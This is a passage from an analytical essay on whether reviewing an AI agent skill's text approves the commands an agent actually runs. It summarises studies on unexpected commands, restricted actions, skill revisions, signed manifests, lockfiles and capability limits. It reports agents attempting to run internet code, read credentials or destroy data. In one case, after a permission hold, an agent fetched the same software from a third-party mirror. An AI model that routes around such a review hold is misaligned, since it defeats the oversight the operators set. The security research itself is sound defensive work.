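All 50 of those commands were in the generic shell_exec class. The agent never turned a documented step into something more severe than the skill already contained. The researchers report this themselves, and it makes the finding much less alarming than "a third of commands were unforeseen" suggests.

It is only partly reassuring, because the classifier also assigns the generic class to commands it fails to recognise. In the researchers' tests, the product identified the right severity for only 52% of equivalent rewrites of known commands, averaged over eight rewriting methods. A severe command among the 50 could therefore have gone unnoticed, although the researchers have published all 144 for others to check.

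Their selection of skills probably raised the figure. They kept a skill only if at least one of its code blocks was of a more specific kind than shell_exec, which left about 1% of publishers' first skills. They reasoned that a document with only generic commands doesn't meaningfully limit what an agent does. But an ordinary command can count as unexpected only if the skill has no generic code block, so none of the 50 would have counted in a skill whose blocks were all generic.

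Labeling by the most severe kind may have raised it further. Suppose a skill has a single code block that prints the Python version and then runs an installer from the internet. The classifier labels the whole block as running remote code. If the agent then checks the Python version with a slightly different command, that command counts as a kind found in no code block, even though the block also checks the version. Taneja and Weber don't report how many of the 50 arose this way.

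The 50 unexpected commands came from 14 of the 39 skills, so they aren't 50 independent findings. Each affected skill produced about 3.6 of them, while the average skill produced 3.7 commands of any kind. Nearly everything the agent ran in those 14 skills was therefore probably "unexpected", which points more to something about the documents than to the agent repeatedly departing from them. The published confidence interval of 27.0% to 43.1% treats the commands as independent. Counted by skill, the rate is 36% (14 of 39), with an interval of about 23% to 52%.

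The researchers also classified only the code blocks, while a human reviewer reads the prose too. If the prose tells the agent to make sure the program works before finishing, a reviewer will expect test commands, but the classifier would count them as unexpected if the code blocks contained only an installer. The share of commands that would have surprised a person who read the whole file is therefore probably below 34.7%, perhaps well below.

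An agent without the skill might also have looked around the folder and checked its tools, so the skill may not have caused some of the commands. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a way to test this by running the same task with and without the skill from identical starting states. Taneja and Weber report no such comparison, and they used one model on one day.

The literal claim still holds. The commands are part of the executed artifact, the model wrote nearly all of them, and a reviewer could not have learned their exact text from reading SKILL.md. There is much weaker evidence that this leads agents to do things a sensible reviewer would not have foreseen.

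### Restricted actions with 23 of 53 cleared skills

In a companion study, Taneja and Weber looked at actions that the skill did document. Pheo's product distinguishes 33 kinds of action and never lets an agent perform 13 of them unattended, however good the agent's record. Taneja and Weber took 54 skills that, like the 705 found in the registry, had passed all the scanners but included such an action in their instructions. They gave the agent, again Claude Sonnet 5, the text of SKILL.md in its context, told it to install the skill and confirm that it worked, and allowed it at most four turns.

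The agent produced at least one command with 53 of the skills, and it attempted a restricted action with 23 of those (43.4%, interval 29.8% to 57.7%). It tried to run code from the internet with 22 skills, to read credentials with two and to destroy data with one, with some skills counted more than once. The product stopped the agent in all 23 cases.

An earlier version of the study had found such attempts with only 4 of 54 skills. The researchers think this was mainly because the agent's commands hadn't run. Without any output, the agent spent its four turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step. A pilot with execution switched off produced the same behaviour. The new study also took only one skill per publisher and was stricter about which documented actions qualified, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Still, a broken test environment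 can make a skill look safer than it is.

Every one of these skills documented a restricted action, so the 23 cases don't show agents departing from what a reviewer read. They show that a reviewer who reads an instruction still can't be sure whether the agent will carry it out. With the other 30 skills, the agent never attempted a restricted action, though it might have with more turns. In one of the 23 cases, the agent first tried to install a drawing tool in the ordinary way, and the product held that attempt for review. The agent then tried to get the same software through a third-party mirror instead, which the classifier counted as running code from the internet.

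The container affected the results too. Seven of the skills used Homebrew, an installer common on Macs. When it failed in the Linux container, one agent fetched and ran code from the internet instead, which it might not have needed to do on a Mac. In other cases, a failed installation may have prevented an attempt that would have happened on a real laptop, so the container could have skewed the results either way.

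Taneja and Weber estimate from these results that about 281 of the 705 skills would lead an agent to a restricted action in a comparable run. That figure seems too precise, because the test used one skill per publisher, but most of the 705 repeat Oomol's installation command. The true number therefore depends mostly on how an agent responds to that command.

### What happens when somebody revises a skill

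Reviewing a skill's text would be of little use if agents often ignored it. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how closely agents' behaviour follows the text by giving them the first and last versions of real skills from public repositories. They looked for revisions that added a concrete rule, such as a command to run or a file to read. For each rule, a language model wrote a user request that needed the rule but didn't mention it.

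In one skill for organising notes, the maintainer added an instruction to read an index file before filing anything. The researchers asked 16 models, five times each, to file a note. None of the 80 answers mentioned the index with the old version of the skill, and 43 did with the new one. Across 300 such rules, the 16 models followed the added rule 41 percentage points more often on average with the new version than with the old.

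These were single answers, and a model can mention a file without ever opening it. The researchers therefore also ran agents on 80 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could see whether the agent took the required action:

| Model | Name and description only | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% |
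| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% |

The new version raised the rate by 23 points on average (interval 15 to 31). Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used also rated the finished work correct more often, by about 10 points for the three agents they assessed.

The effect came mainly from information the old skill lacked. The sandbox study found no detectable gain when the old version already named the command or file. In single answers from four models, unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect, and revisions to only the prose or examples changed compliance with an existing rule by less than two points. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points on the eight models tested.

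Reviewers comparing two versions can easily see the edits with the largest effects, which add or remove a named command or file. The study covers only rules that a program can check by looking for exact text, so the effect of rewording a rule that calls for judgement, such as which files "look machine-generated", remains unknown. The requests were also chosen because they needed the rule, but in a sample of later real changes to the relevant files, only about a quarter did.

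The figures above come from runs in which the whole skill was in the model's context from the start. When agents had to decide whether to open SKILL.md, as they do in most products, the average gain fell to 12 points. The sandbox showed an agent only the first and last 2,000 characters of anything it read, so the agent could see less of a file than a reviewer who had read all of it. As a result, the new rule was missing from the displayed text in about 30% of the readings by the two agents examined. Even when the rule was displayed, Sonnet 4.5 acted on it in 88% of runs and the larger Qwen model in 61%.

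### The same knowledge in one file or several

A reviewer might reasonably ignore a change that only moves text between files. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a change affects an agent in *SkillJuror*, rewriting the skills for 82 benchmark tasks in two layouts. One layout put all the instructions in a single file, and the other used a short SKILL.md listing which supporting files the agent should open and when.

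To keep the knowledge the same, the researchers reorganised the first layout to make the second, and compared the commands, thresholds and required outputs in the two. A language model then checked 968 items against a list of criteria and objected to three, which people reviewed and accepted. GPT-5.4, working in the Codex harness, attempted each task five times with each layout.

| Measure | Single file | Several files |
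|---|---|---|
| Different skill files opened per attempt | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Times per attempt that the agent put a file's content to use | 1.33 | 3.92 |
| Share of skill use in the last third of the attempt | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Attempts that passed the task's tests | 172 of 410 | 189 of 410 |

Part of the first difference is unavoidable, since an agent can't open four files if the skill has only one or two. The second difference is more informative, but a language model decided what counted as using the content. With multiple files, the agent also returned to the skill later, often while checking or repairing something, whereas with a single file it mostly read the instructions at the beginning.

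The pass rate rose by only 4.1 points, with a margin of error of 6.0 points, so there may have been no improvement. Results improved on 23 tasks, worsened on 15 and stayed the same on 44. With five attempts per task, some of those changes are surely due to chance, but a few were large. On a task about reproducing a machine-learning method, the agent went from no passes to five. On one about finding a planet's orbital period, it fell from five passes to three after it read the supporting files and worked carefully but computed the wrong number.

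Layout therefore affects which instructions are in the model's context at a given time, even if the total content stays the same. In the formatter skill, the list of exceptions is in a separate file that the agent opens only if it is unsure. If the list were moved into SKILL.md, the agent would read it every time it used the skill. A reviewer who read both files would see no new instruction, but an agent that had been wrongly confident and never opened the list might now skip a file it should skip. The move would change the digest, so a company that requires new approval for every changed digest would catch it.

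### One unchanged skill with different models

Two studies have compared how different models benefit from the same skills, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. On 32 tasks (36.78%), the same skill helped one combination and hurt another. In one case, DeepSeek in the Codex harness passed all three attempts without the skill but ran out of time on all three with it. GPT passed every time in the same harness with the same skill.

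*SkillEval* (2026) also used 87 tasks and found the benefits largely consistent across 18 models. For each pair of models, it compared tasks on which the skill's benefit differed clearly, and calculated the proportion of comparisons in which the same task gained more with both models. Chance would give 0.5. Of the 153 pairs of models, 103 scored above 0.7, and the lowest score was 0.385.

Both findings can be true because *SkillEval* leaves out the close calls and so measures agreement about large effects, while a count of gains and losses includes small ones. With three attempts per task, a single unlucky run can turn a gain into a loss, so 36.78% probably overstates the real conflict. The most useful skills are mostly the same across models, but a given skill can still fail with a particular model.

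The same model can follow a skill differently in a different harness. *Skill-Use* (2026) scored models on how well they followed skills in two harnesses. The strongest models behaved similarly in both, but for middling open models, results in one harness were a poor predictor of results in the other. In both harnesses, every model was better at respecting a prohibition than at carrying out a full procedure.

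These studies mostly measure success, which can hide what the agent did. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what agents did when they ran skills that contradict themselves. About two-thirds of the 575 skills they audited had at least one contradiction. One skill for drawing charts, for example, requires the agent to sort the data before plotting it, but its example script doesn't sort.

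A person reviewing that skill might rely on the instructions or on the script, and so might a model. The researchers built 49 tasks that each depended on one such contradiction. They ran three models three times per task, with both the original skill and a repaired copy. They counted the agent as having followed the error if a check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one.

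| Model | Runs that read the skill | Runs that followed the error into failure | Runs that met the error but still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 44 of 147 (30%) | 40 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 35 of 147 (24%) | 33 (22%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 18 of 147 (12%) | 82 (56%) |

Nearly every run read the skill, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. DeepSeek worked around the error more than twice as often as either of the other two models. All three had the same bytes and the same task, but whether the defect reached the user depended on the model.

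The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed each task so that the contradiction mattered and was laborious to avoid. The comparison between models is also somewhat rough, because Qwen ran in a compressed form and DeepSeek ran without its extended reasoning. But the study is the closest available test of the shared-reading condition for honest skills. A reviewer who saw the chart skill succeed with DeepSeek could not safely conclude that it would work for a colleague using Haiku.

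### Repeating the same run

The same model with the same skill can behave differently from one run to the next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between an agent calling different tools, or calling them in a different order, and calling the same tools with different arguments. It hypothesizes that arguments vary more. With the formatter, for example, an agent might run format.py every time but sometimes on one file and sometimes on the whole folder. A record that listed only tool names would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to the user.

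A reviewer who tests a skill needs to know how many runs are enough. Suppose an unwanted action has probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. If n runs pass without the action, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that

```
p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

After one clean run this limit is 95%, which is almost uninformative. After three clean runs it is 63%, and after 60 it is just under 5%. Taneja and Weber ran each skill once in each study. Their averages across skills are still meaningful, but the agent could well behave differently on another run of the 30 skills with which it attempted nothing restricted.

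In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have designed a much larger set of repeated runs, 20,400 in all, to measure whether an agent uses a relevant skill at all. They plan to combine two models with four harnesses and repeat each condition ten times with identical inputs. Before the main tests, the agent must use each skill in all 60 trials in Claude Code, for the statistical reason just given. They also plan to test whether a skill's presence alone makes an agent take actions that nobody requested, which would be especially useful to know for security.

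Occasional omissions add up in their example workflow, where a task needs four skills and the agent independently uses each with probability 0.6. It uses all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If a company's security check is a skill, an agent that misses it could be worse than one that misreads it. Even if a reviewer has approved every word of the check, it does nothing in a session where the agent doesn't load it.

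Test runs can also miss behaviour for reasons that repetition alone doesn't fix. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports results from running thousands of skills in a sandbox and treats them as a minimum. One family of skills included a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no file in the skill mentioned the script, so the test agent never ran it. A person who opened every file would have found it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) points out that a sandbox run without malicious behaviour doesn't show that a skill is benign, because the agent chooses which actions to attempt.

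Reading can't replace testing either. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared scores for the documents of 62 skills in production use with the improvement those skills produced in live runs. The rank correlation was −0.018 for a score based on structure and −0.027 for one from a language model, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. The intervals run from about −0.27 to 0.23, so a weak relationship remains possible. These scores measured the documents' quality, not their safety, and a security reviewer might do better. To find out what format-code does on Friday, someone would have to read all its files and run it many times with the user's model and harness.

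## Whether skills differ from other software in kind or in degree

Moved tags, tampered builds and pages that change after a scan affect skills and ordinary packages in much the same way. Some researchers argue that skills also break the link between review and execution in a way that packages don't. Put together from several papers, their argument runs:

1. A skill's instructions reach the machine only through commands that a model composes.
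2. Those commands depend on the model, the task, the conversation and the other loaded skills.
3. None of these is in the reviewed artifact.
4. So approving the artifact does not approve what runs.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026) come closest to stating the full argument in *Agent Skill Security*, a July survey and test of threats at each stage of a skill's life. They accept that SBOMs, SLSA and Sigstore work very well for distributing code, but call them "fundamentally blind to the semantic layer of LLM-driven execution". They mean that a signature can show that nobody has altered a skill, but not how an agent will interpret it. Taneja and Weber title one of their findings "The Scanned Artifact Is Not the Executed Artifact", and add that an unchanged skill can produce different actions on different runs. According to *SkillSentry*, evidence from the artifact "does not establish reachability or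 causality", meaning that it can't show whether an agent will ever reach a suspicious instruction, or whether the skill caused what the agent did.

SafeDep, by contrast, thinks skills need the same scrutiny as any open-source package. Its list of threats mostly supports that view. Six of the eleven, including lookalike names, hijacked repositories and unpinned dependencies, have close counterparts among ordinary packages. Others, such as malicious instructions hidden in a skill's description, need a model to act on them, but a careful reviewer can still find them in the folder. The list doesn't include harmless text that an agent acts on in a way the reviewer didn't expect.

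Badhe and Tiwari also overstate the contrast in places. They write that, unlike conventional packages, updated skills may come into use without anyone reviewing them. Users of the npm package event-stream also received its malicious dependency without anyone reviewing it.

### Scripts that run as written

Many skills contain code, so not all of their instructions reach the machine through a model. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* calls it a misconception that skills are "just markdown files", because the folders can also hold scripts and data. Once format.py starts, Python runs it the same way whichever model gave the command. The check that Liao and colleagues run on cached Python files compares bytes, so its result doesn't depend on a model or on the wording of SKILL.md. People can therefore check whether the script that runs is the one somebody reviewed without predicting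 what the model will do. Claude Code skills can also register hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after each edit to a file.

The argument's defenders can reply by limiting the claim to written instructions. Anthropic's launch post for skills says Claude runs bundled code "at its discretion". The model decides whether to run format.py, on which files and with what options. If it passes the script a folder of 400 files instead of one file, the script will run exactly as written and tidy all 400.

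Much of the code in skills is outside scripts. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,063 skills with more than 100 downloads each and found that 75% contained fragments such as shell commands with blanks to fill in. A weather skill, for example, gives a command that needs the agent to supply the city. Such a fragment looks like code to a reviewer, but the model reads it and writes its own version. The first premise holds if it is limited to prose and fragments, which still make up a large part of most skills.

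### The model as an interpreter

Chen and colleagues also provide the best slogan for the opposing view: "skills are code, and LLMs are processors". On that view a skill is one more program that depends on whatever runs it. The two cases look alike when written side by side:

```
ordinary program:   result   = I(p, x, e)
agent skill:        commands = M(k, u, h, o, r)
```

Here, I is an interpreter such as Python, p is the program, x is its input, and e is the settings and surrounding files. M is the model in its harness, k is the skill, u is the user's task, h is the conversation so far, o is the other loaded skills, and r is the model's random choices. The reviewer reads only p or k. If depending on unreviewed things were enough to break the assumption, no Python program would satisfy it. People exempt Python from the closure condition because they already trust it, and they could exempt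 the model on the same grounds. Even the other loaded skills have a counterpart in ordinary software, since one JavaScript library can redefine a built-in function for every other library on a web page.

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, argue for watching a skill run as well as reading it, because its behaviour depends on how people use it, on the files and services around it, and on what happens over several steps. This is true and useful to an auditor. Their system, which runs each skill in conditions chosen to bring out its risks, classified 90 of 100 test skills correctly, against 77 for the best scanner that only read the files. But these kinds of dependence don't separate skills from other software. In their example, a skill for organising files looks routine until it runs in a folder that contains credentials, and so would a Python script with the same rule for choosing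 files.

The defenders' better reply is that a model depends on its surroundings in a less orderly way than Python does. Chen and colleagues provide some of the evidence. With one skill for scheduling workdays, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a minimal harness and 0 in another called OpenCode. OpenCode adds long documentation about its tools to the context, and with that extra text the model misformatted its output. In another case, a skill recommended a JavaScript library for making slides, and the model devstral-small mistook the library for a command-line program and kept running commands that couldn't work. Without the skill, it used a different library and scored 95.

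These examples were picked to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. Still, Python has no similar problem, since a long manual in the same folder doesn't change how it reads a comma. A skill shares the model's context with the system prompt, the conversation, the descriptions of other skills and the request. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* warns that once Claude loads a skill, every token in it competes with the rest of the context.

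The second and third premises are true, but they are true of nearly all software, so they can't support the argument alone. Its defenders also need to claim that nobody has published a definition of how M must respond when one of its inputs changes. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a tool can analyse source code using its grammar and types, while a tool for skills must first work out from prose what the skill requires.

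### Identity and prediction

Critics can accept everything so far and still reject the conclusion, because the agent had loaded exactly the text the colleague approved when it formatted the generated database script. The colleague had only mispredicted the text's effect. Comparing digests would catch a registry delivering a different file, but not this kind of failure. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for files that one agent session leaves for another. A record of where such a file came from helps the agent understand it, but "cannot alone establish whether an operation complies with the current task".

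The defenders can answer that the critics should look at the commands, which the operating system acts on, rather than at SKILL.md, and that nobody has reviewed those commands. Nobody reviews the bytecode that Python makes from format.py either, but people accept it because a checker can derive it from the source, which puts it in the set that Liao and colleagues call Recon. For the instruction "skip files that look machine-generated", the corresponding set would contain every series of commands that counts as following it. No compiler can produce that set, and sensible people would disagree about what belongs in it.

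There is also a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if approving a skill requires its text to fix every command, and that standard is too strict, since even a Python program doesn't fix its own input. A fairer standard is that approval carries over if

```
M(k, u, h, o, r) ∈ A
```

for all the tasks, conversations, other skills and random choices that users are likely to meet, where A is the set of command sequences that the reviewer would accept. A skill can meet this standard even if the agent never writes the same command twice. Many of the commands that Taneja and Weber counted as unexpected, about a third of the total, would presumably have been acceptable. I think the argument therefore establishes something weaker than its conclusion. The colleague needs evidence about how the agent behaves as well as evidence about the text, but the approval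 isn't worthless without it.

### A skill that only calls one pinned script

Four cases test how much of the dispute remains. In the easiest case, SKILL.md tells the agent to run scripts/format.py on the file the user names, without changing the command. The script uses only Python's standard library, and the company checks the folder's digest whenever the agent loads it. Anthropic recommends such exact instructions for fragile operations. Its guide gives the example of a database migration, where the agent is told "Run exactly this script" and forbidden to add options.

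The colleague has now read nearly all the code that touches the user's file. Defenders of a difference in kind have to concede that this review provides about as much assurance as a review of the same script in an ordinary package. The agent may still fail to load the skill, name the wrong file or run something else afterwards. Even "Run exactly this script" is a natural-language instruction that works only if the model follows it.

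Agents do not follow set procedures very reliably. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11 public skills for work such as regulatory compliance, where following the steps is part of getting the job right. Agents working from SKILL.md met on average between 26.2% and 54.0% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. The procedures were long, so an agent would probably do much better with a single command.

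SIGIL is a compiler that turns a skill's procedure into a program that calls the model only where the skill needs judgement. One of the 11 skills, on American rules for health data, requires a check for a signed agreement before anyone sends patient data to an outside company. The compiled version can't send the data until the check has passed. The program still relies on the model to identify patient data, and the model can make mistakes.

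Programs compiled with Claude Opus 5 met 100% of the measured requirements with all four models. Another model, GPT-5, did the scoring and could see the program's structure as well as a record of each run, so it may have given some credit for the structure itself. I doubt this explains most of such a large gap. A company that used such a compiler would also need to review the compiled program, because a model interprets the skill during compilation. One of the three models that Dantanarayana and colleagues used as compilers dropped 2.5% of the mandatory requirements.

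A skill can therefore be partly ordinary software. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system designed on this principle, which turns an operation into code only if the code passes validation and leaves the rest to the model. Passing every operation through a model adds needless uncertainty, while compiling the whole skill gives up flexibility where a decision depends on context. The critics are right that many operations in a skill belong with ordinary code, but some don't, and people often write skills for those operations.

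### A model with fixed weights and deterministic output

In principle, the company could instead run its own copy of a model, never change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and set it up so that the same context always produces the same output. That would remove r from the formula. Most hosted services don't promise this consistency, partly because they process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic.

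The colleague could then record the model's digest along with the skill's and reproduce any run exactly. One test would show what the agent does in that context, whereas a model that makes random choices might need 60. So the argument doesn't depend on randomness, and its defenders can't rest their case on agents behaving differently from one run to the next.

Determinism and Rice's theorem give the critics less support than they might hope. Determinism makes a skill's behaviour repeatable, but not predictable from its text. The next user has another file, another conversation and perhaps another skill installed, and a test in one context is weak evidence about behaviour in a different one. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial properties of what programs do, but people can often prove something about one particular program, and nobody can do the same for an English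 instruction and a large model.

Fixed weights provide no separate standard for judging whether a model's output is correct, even if they count as a complete definition because anyone could compute the output from them. Some programming languages have been defined in roughly this way. Perl 5 has no formal standard, and what its interpreter does largely settles what a Perl program means. But Perl also has documentation, and programmers can report a bug when the interpreter departs from it. If the agent formats the database script, no one can tell from the weights whether it misread the instruction, because every output is correct if the weights are the definition. Badhe and Tiwari assume in their threat model that the language model functions correctly, but it is hard to say what that would mean for an instruction like this one.

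### A written procedure for a human contractor

Suppose the company prints SKILL.md and gives it to a contractor, who tidies the files by hand. Anthropic itself compares a skill to "an onboarding guide for a new hire". The contractor also interprets the text, draws on knowledge that isn't in it and decides what looks machine-generated. The company wouldn't treat its approval of the text as approval of everything the contractor did that week. It would rely on the contract, limits on the contractor's access and someone checking the work.

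This supports the defenders, because the written part of a skill is more like a manual than a package. But it also makes the failure less novel. It may be new to software supply chains, which used to end in a machine that followed fixed rules, but organisations have approved written procedures for centuries, knowing that people would use judgement in carrying them out.

Taneja and Weber compare registries to a bank that verifies a customer when the account opens and then screens every transfer. The verified customer, they write, "is not a promise about the transfer attempted on day four hundred". The analogy is a good argument for watching actions as well as artifacts, but it fits skills less closely, because a bank's customer isn't carrying out instructions that the bank has reviewed.

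Most differences between the contractor and the agent make the agent harder to approve. Both can ask when unsure, but only the contractor can be held legally responsible for the work. Different contractors will also make different mistakes, whereas thousands of users may run the same skill with the same model and get the same misreading. That consistency also makes the agent easier to test than a contractor, since a company can run it through the procedure 60 times overnight.

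### An unchanged skill after a model upgrade

In the last case, the skill's bytes stay pinned while the company moves to a newer model. The critics can point out that upgrading Python can also change what an unchanged program does, and that web pages run in browsers that update themselves. Sensible teams test again after an upgrade.

Much of what goes wrong with ageing skills is just as familiar from other software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that changes in outside services, tools or data formats can make a correct skill misbehave "without any modification to the skill itself". *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) sorts such changes into eight types, drawn from failures in ordinary software maintenance and from real records of software changes. The types include moved web addresses, new versions of a dependency and new ways of logging in, but not a change of model.

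It isn't clear how much a change of model matters. Anthropic tells authors that a skill's effectiveness "depends on the underlying model" and that instructions that suit its strongest model may need more detail for a smaller one. Chen and colleagues found that adding skills lowered the score on 7% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and on 25% with the much smaller Qwen3-30B. But these comparisons are between strong and weak models, whereas an upgrade usually replaces a strong model with a stronger one.

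Wang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on successive model generations, and it supports the critics. Older and newer models gained about equally from revisions to skills, and maintainers gave a model-related reason for few of those revisions. If upgrades often broke skills, maintainers would presumably mention it more. But a maintainer may not know why a skill stopped working, and similar average gains can hide opposite changes in individual skills.

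The critics have to concede that a team will have more trouble finding what changed after a model upgrade than after a change to a programming language. When Python 3 changed the result of 7 / 2, its developers documented the change, and programmers could search their code for divisions. A company that upgrades its model gets no list of the sentences in a skill that the new model interprets differently, and it can do little more than test the skill again on the cases it has thought of.

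### What each side has to concede

The cases differ in whether a run can be repeated, and in whether anything outside the model can settle a disagreement about what the text meant:

| Case | Does the same run repeat? | What can settle a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python script | Yes, with a few documented exceptions | Python's documentation |
| Skill that calls one pinned script | The script does, the agent's use of it may not | Python's documentation, for the script only |
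| Skill with a fixed, deterministic model | Yes, in an identical context | Nothing comparable |
| Procedure for a contractor | No | The contract and the customs of the trade, in part |
| Unchanged skill after a model upgrade | Not across the upgrade | Nothing comparable |

Those who argue that skills differ in kind have to give up the claim that depending on a model, a task or a conversation makes skills special. They also have to drop bundled scripts from the argument and weaken its conclusion. Their critics can't treat the model as just another interpreter while nobody can say what correct interpretation would be. SafeDep's advice is right as a minimum, since a skill needs all the scrutiny a package needs, but applying the same scrutiny to the skill's prose won't reveal how a particular agent will interpret it.

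Both sides can agree that the usual tools can secure the same-bytes and derivation conditions for a skill as well as for a package. Closure is harder, because other loaded skills, like late-fetched material, can supply instructions that the reviewer never saw. A defender could add that the model supplies code from outside the artifact whenever it writes a command. But then every skill would break the closure condition, even one whose agent did only what the colleague expected. It seems better to exempt the model, as people exempt Python, and then ask whether it acted on the skill as the reviewer understood it.

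On the remaining condition, shared reading, I think the defenders are right in a narrow sense that no documentation can settle whether the colleague or the agent has misread an instruction. That could change to some extent. OpenAI, for example, publishes a specification of how its models should behave, including a ranking of whose instructions take priority. If model makers published more detailed rules and tested each release against them, as browser makers do with web standards, skills would look more like ordinary programs. But when an instruction calls for judgement, it's hard to see how anyone could write such a rule without removing the judgement.

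## Tying the review of a skill to what runs

A company can make sure that its agents load the text the colleague approved, even if nobody can say which reading of "skip files that look machine-generated" is correct. It can also limit what the agents can do while following that text, and monitor what they do. Researchers have proposed ways to do all three, and several have released working code, but most of the evidence that these methods work comes from the people who built them.

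### Signed manifests and skills that can't change

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes that each skill come with a manifest, a short file of claims about the skill. For the formatter it might contain:

```
label:         internal
capabilities:  fs.read(project), fs.write.rev(project),
               spawn.proc(python scripts/format.py)
signer:        the colleague's key
version:       4
verification:  DECLARED
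```

The label controls who may load the skill. The capabilities are the kinds of action the skill needs, which here are reading files, making reversible changes to them and starting one program. The verification level records how thoroughly somebody has checked the skill. The colleague signs the manifest and the skill's content together, so an attacker can't attach an approved manifest to different instructions.

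At the start of a session, before the agent reads anything from outside, the harness checks the signature against the company's list of signers. It also checks that the signer has the authority to grant that verification level and that it has no record of a newer version. If any check fails, the skill doesn't load. The company fixes the list of signers before the harness reads any skill, so no later instruction can add a name to it. However, a newly installed harness has no record of earlier versions, and the manifest isn't required to include an expiry date, so the harness would accept an old version with a known fault if the signature was valid.

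The harness also prevents a loaded skill from changing during a session without a person's approval. It logs every attempted edit, including those the person refuses, with the skill's digests before and after. Signing also helps with agents that rewrite their skills between tasks, as EASE does, because an edited skill would no longer match its signature when the next session started.

The signature secures the same-bytes condition but only partly secures closure. If format.py downloads the newest parse-lib each time it runs, that library isn't among the signed files, so its version still needs pinning. Under the proposal, the signed content is typically SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to, so a Python cache file that no instruction mentions might be left out. Signing a digest of the whole folder would be safer. Company signers could use their own keys or Sigstore, and could use execution-aware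 validation to check any caches before signing.

### SkillFortify's lockfile

Skills often depend on other skills, and signing each one separately doesn't determine which versions an agent will use together. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, which writes a lockfile for a whole set of skills. The file lists each skill's exact version, SHA-256 digest, and the capabilities the company allows. The installer recomputes each digest and compares it with the one in the file.

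SkillFortify chooses the versions by solving a logic puzzle. Suppose version 4 of format-code needs version 2 or 3 of a skill called style-rules, and version 3 of style-rules needs network access, which the company forbids. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the constraints are:

```
format-code@4
¬format-code@4 ∨ style-rules@2 ∨ style-rules@3
¬style-rules@2 ∨ ¬style-rules@3
¬style-rules@3
```

The third line allows at most one version of style-rules, and the last line enforces the ban, so the solver has to pick version 2. Ordinary package managers solve similar problems, but their constraints don't cover what a package is allowed to do. Bhardwaj reports a median time of 27 milliseconds for sets of 1,000 skills, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

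The lockfile check happens at installation, so it won't catch an agent that edits SKILL.md afterwards. A company would need to repeat the check whenever a skill loads.

The digests are useful regardless of how well SkillFortify judges the skills themselves, which matters because its results as a scanner vary widely. On Bhardwaj's own benchmark of 540 skills, it raised no false alarms and, going by the published scores, caught about 250 of the 270 malicious ones. *From Instructions to Exploits* tested it on 234 other skills, and the reported percentages imply that it caught 107 of 117 malicious skills but also flagged 80 of 117 benign ones. That paper was comparing SkillFortify with its own scanner, so its researchers had an interest in SkillFortify doing badly. Even so, the large difference in false alarms suggests that the benign skills in Bhardwaj's benchmark were unusually easy to classify.

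### What the published formats require

Authors don't have to do any of this. The Agent Skills format has no field for a digest or a signature, and pinning a plugin in a Claude Code marketplace to a commit is optional.

The optional allowed-tools field is the closest thing to a list of capabilities. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, describes the field as experimental and says that whether it has any effect depends on the product. In an example the review takes from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for saving work to Git lists `git add`, `git commit` and `git status`. If the company's settings permit it, the agent may run those three commands without asking. The permission lasts only for the turn in which the user calls the skill, although the skill's instructions can stay in the context for longer.

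This field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking, but doesn't stop it from requesting other commands. An author who wants users to see fewer prompts has a reason to list more tools, while a reviewer would want fewer listed.

### Refusing what a skill didn't declare

Under a capability limit, a skill's manifest lists the capabilities it needs, and the harness blocks the rest. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* defines nine kinds of capability, including reading under a given path, contacting a given host, starting a program, posting to an outside channel and making a payment. When the model requests a tool, the harness determines which capability the request needs and checks whether the manifest lists it.

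The proposal treats actions differently depending on whether the harness can undo them. It can hold a change to a local file in a buffer and reverse it if something goes wrong, but it can't recall an email. How often a person has to approve irreversible actions depends on the skill's verification level:

| Level | What somebody has done | Irreversible actions that the skill declared |
|---|---|---|
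| UNVERIFIED | Nothing | A person decides each time |
| DECLARED | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its capabilities | Allowed and logged |
| TESTED | The skill has also passed trials with agents told to be destructive | Allowed and logged, and the session stops if the log doesn't match what changed |
| FORMAL | A program has produced a proof that others can check | As for TESTED |

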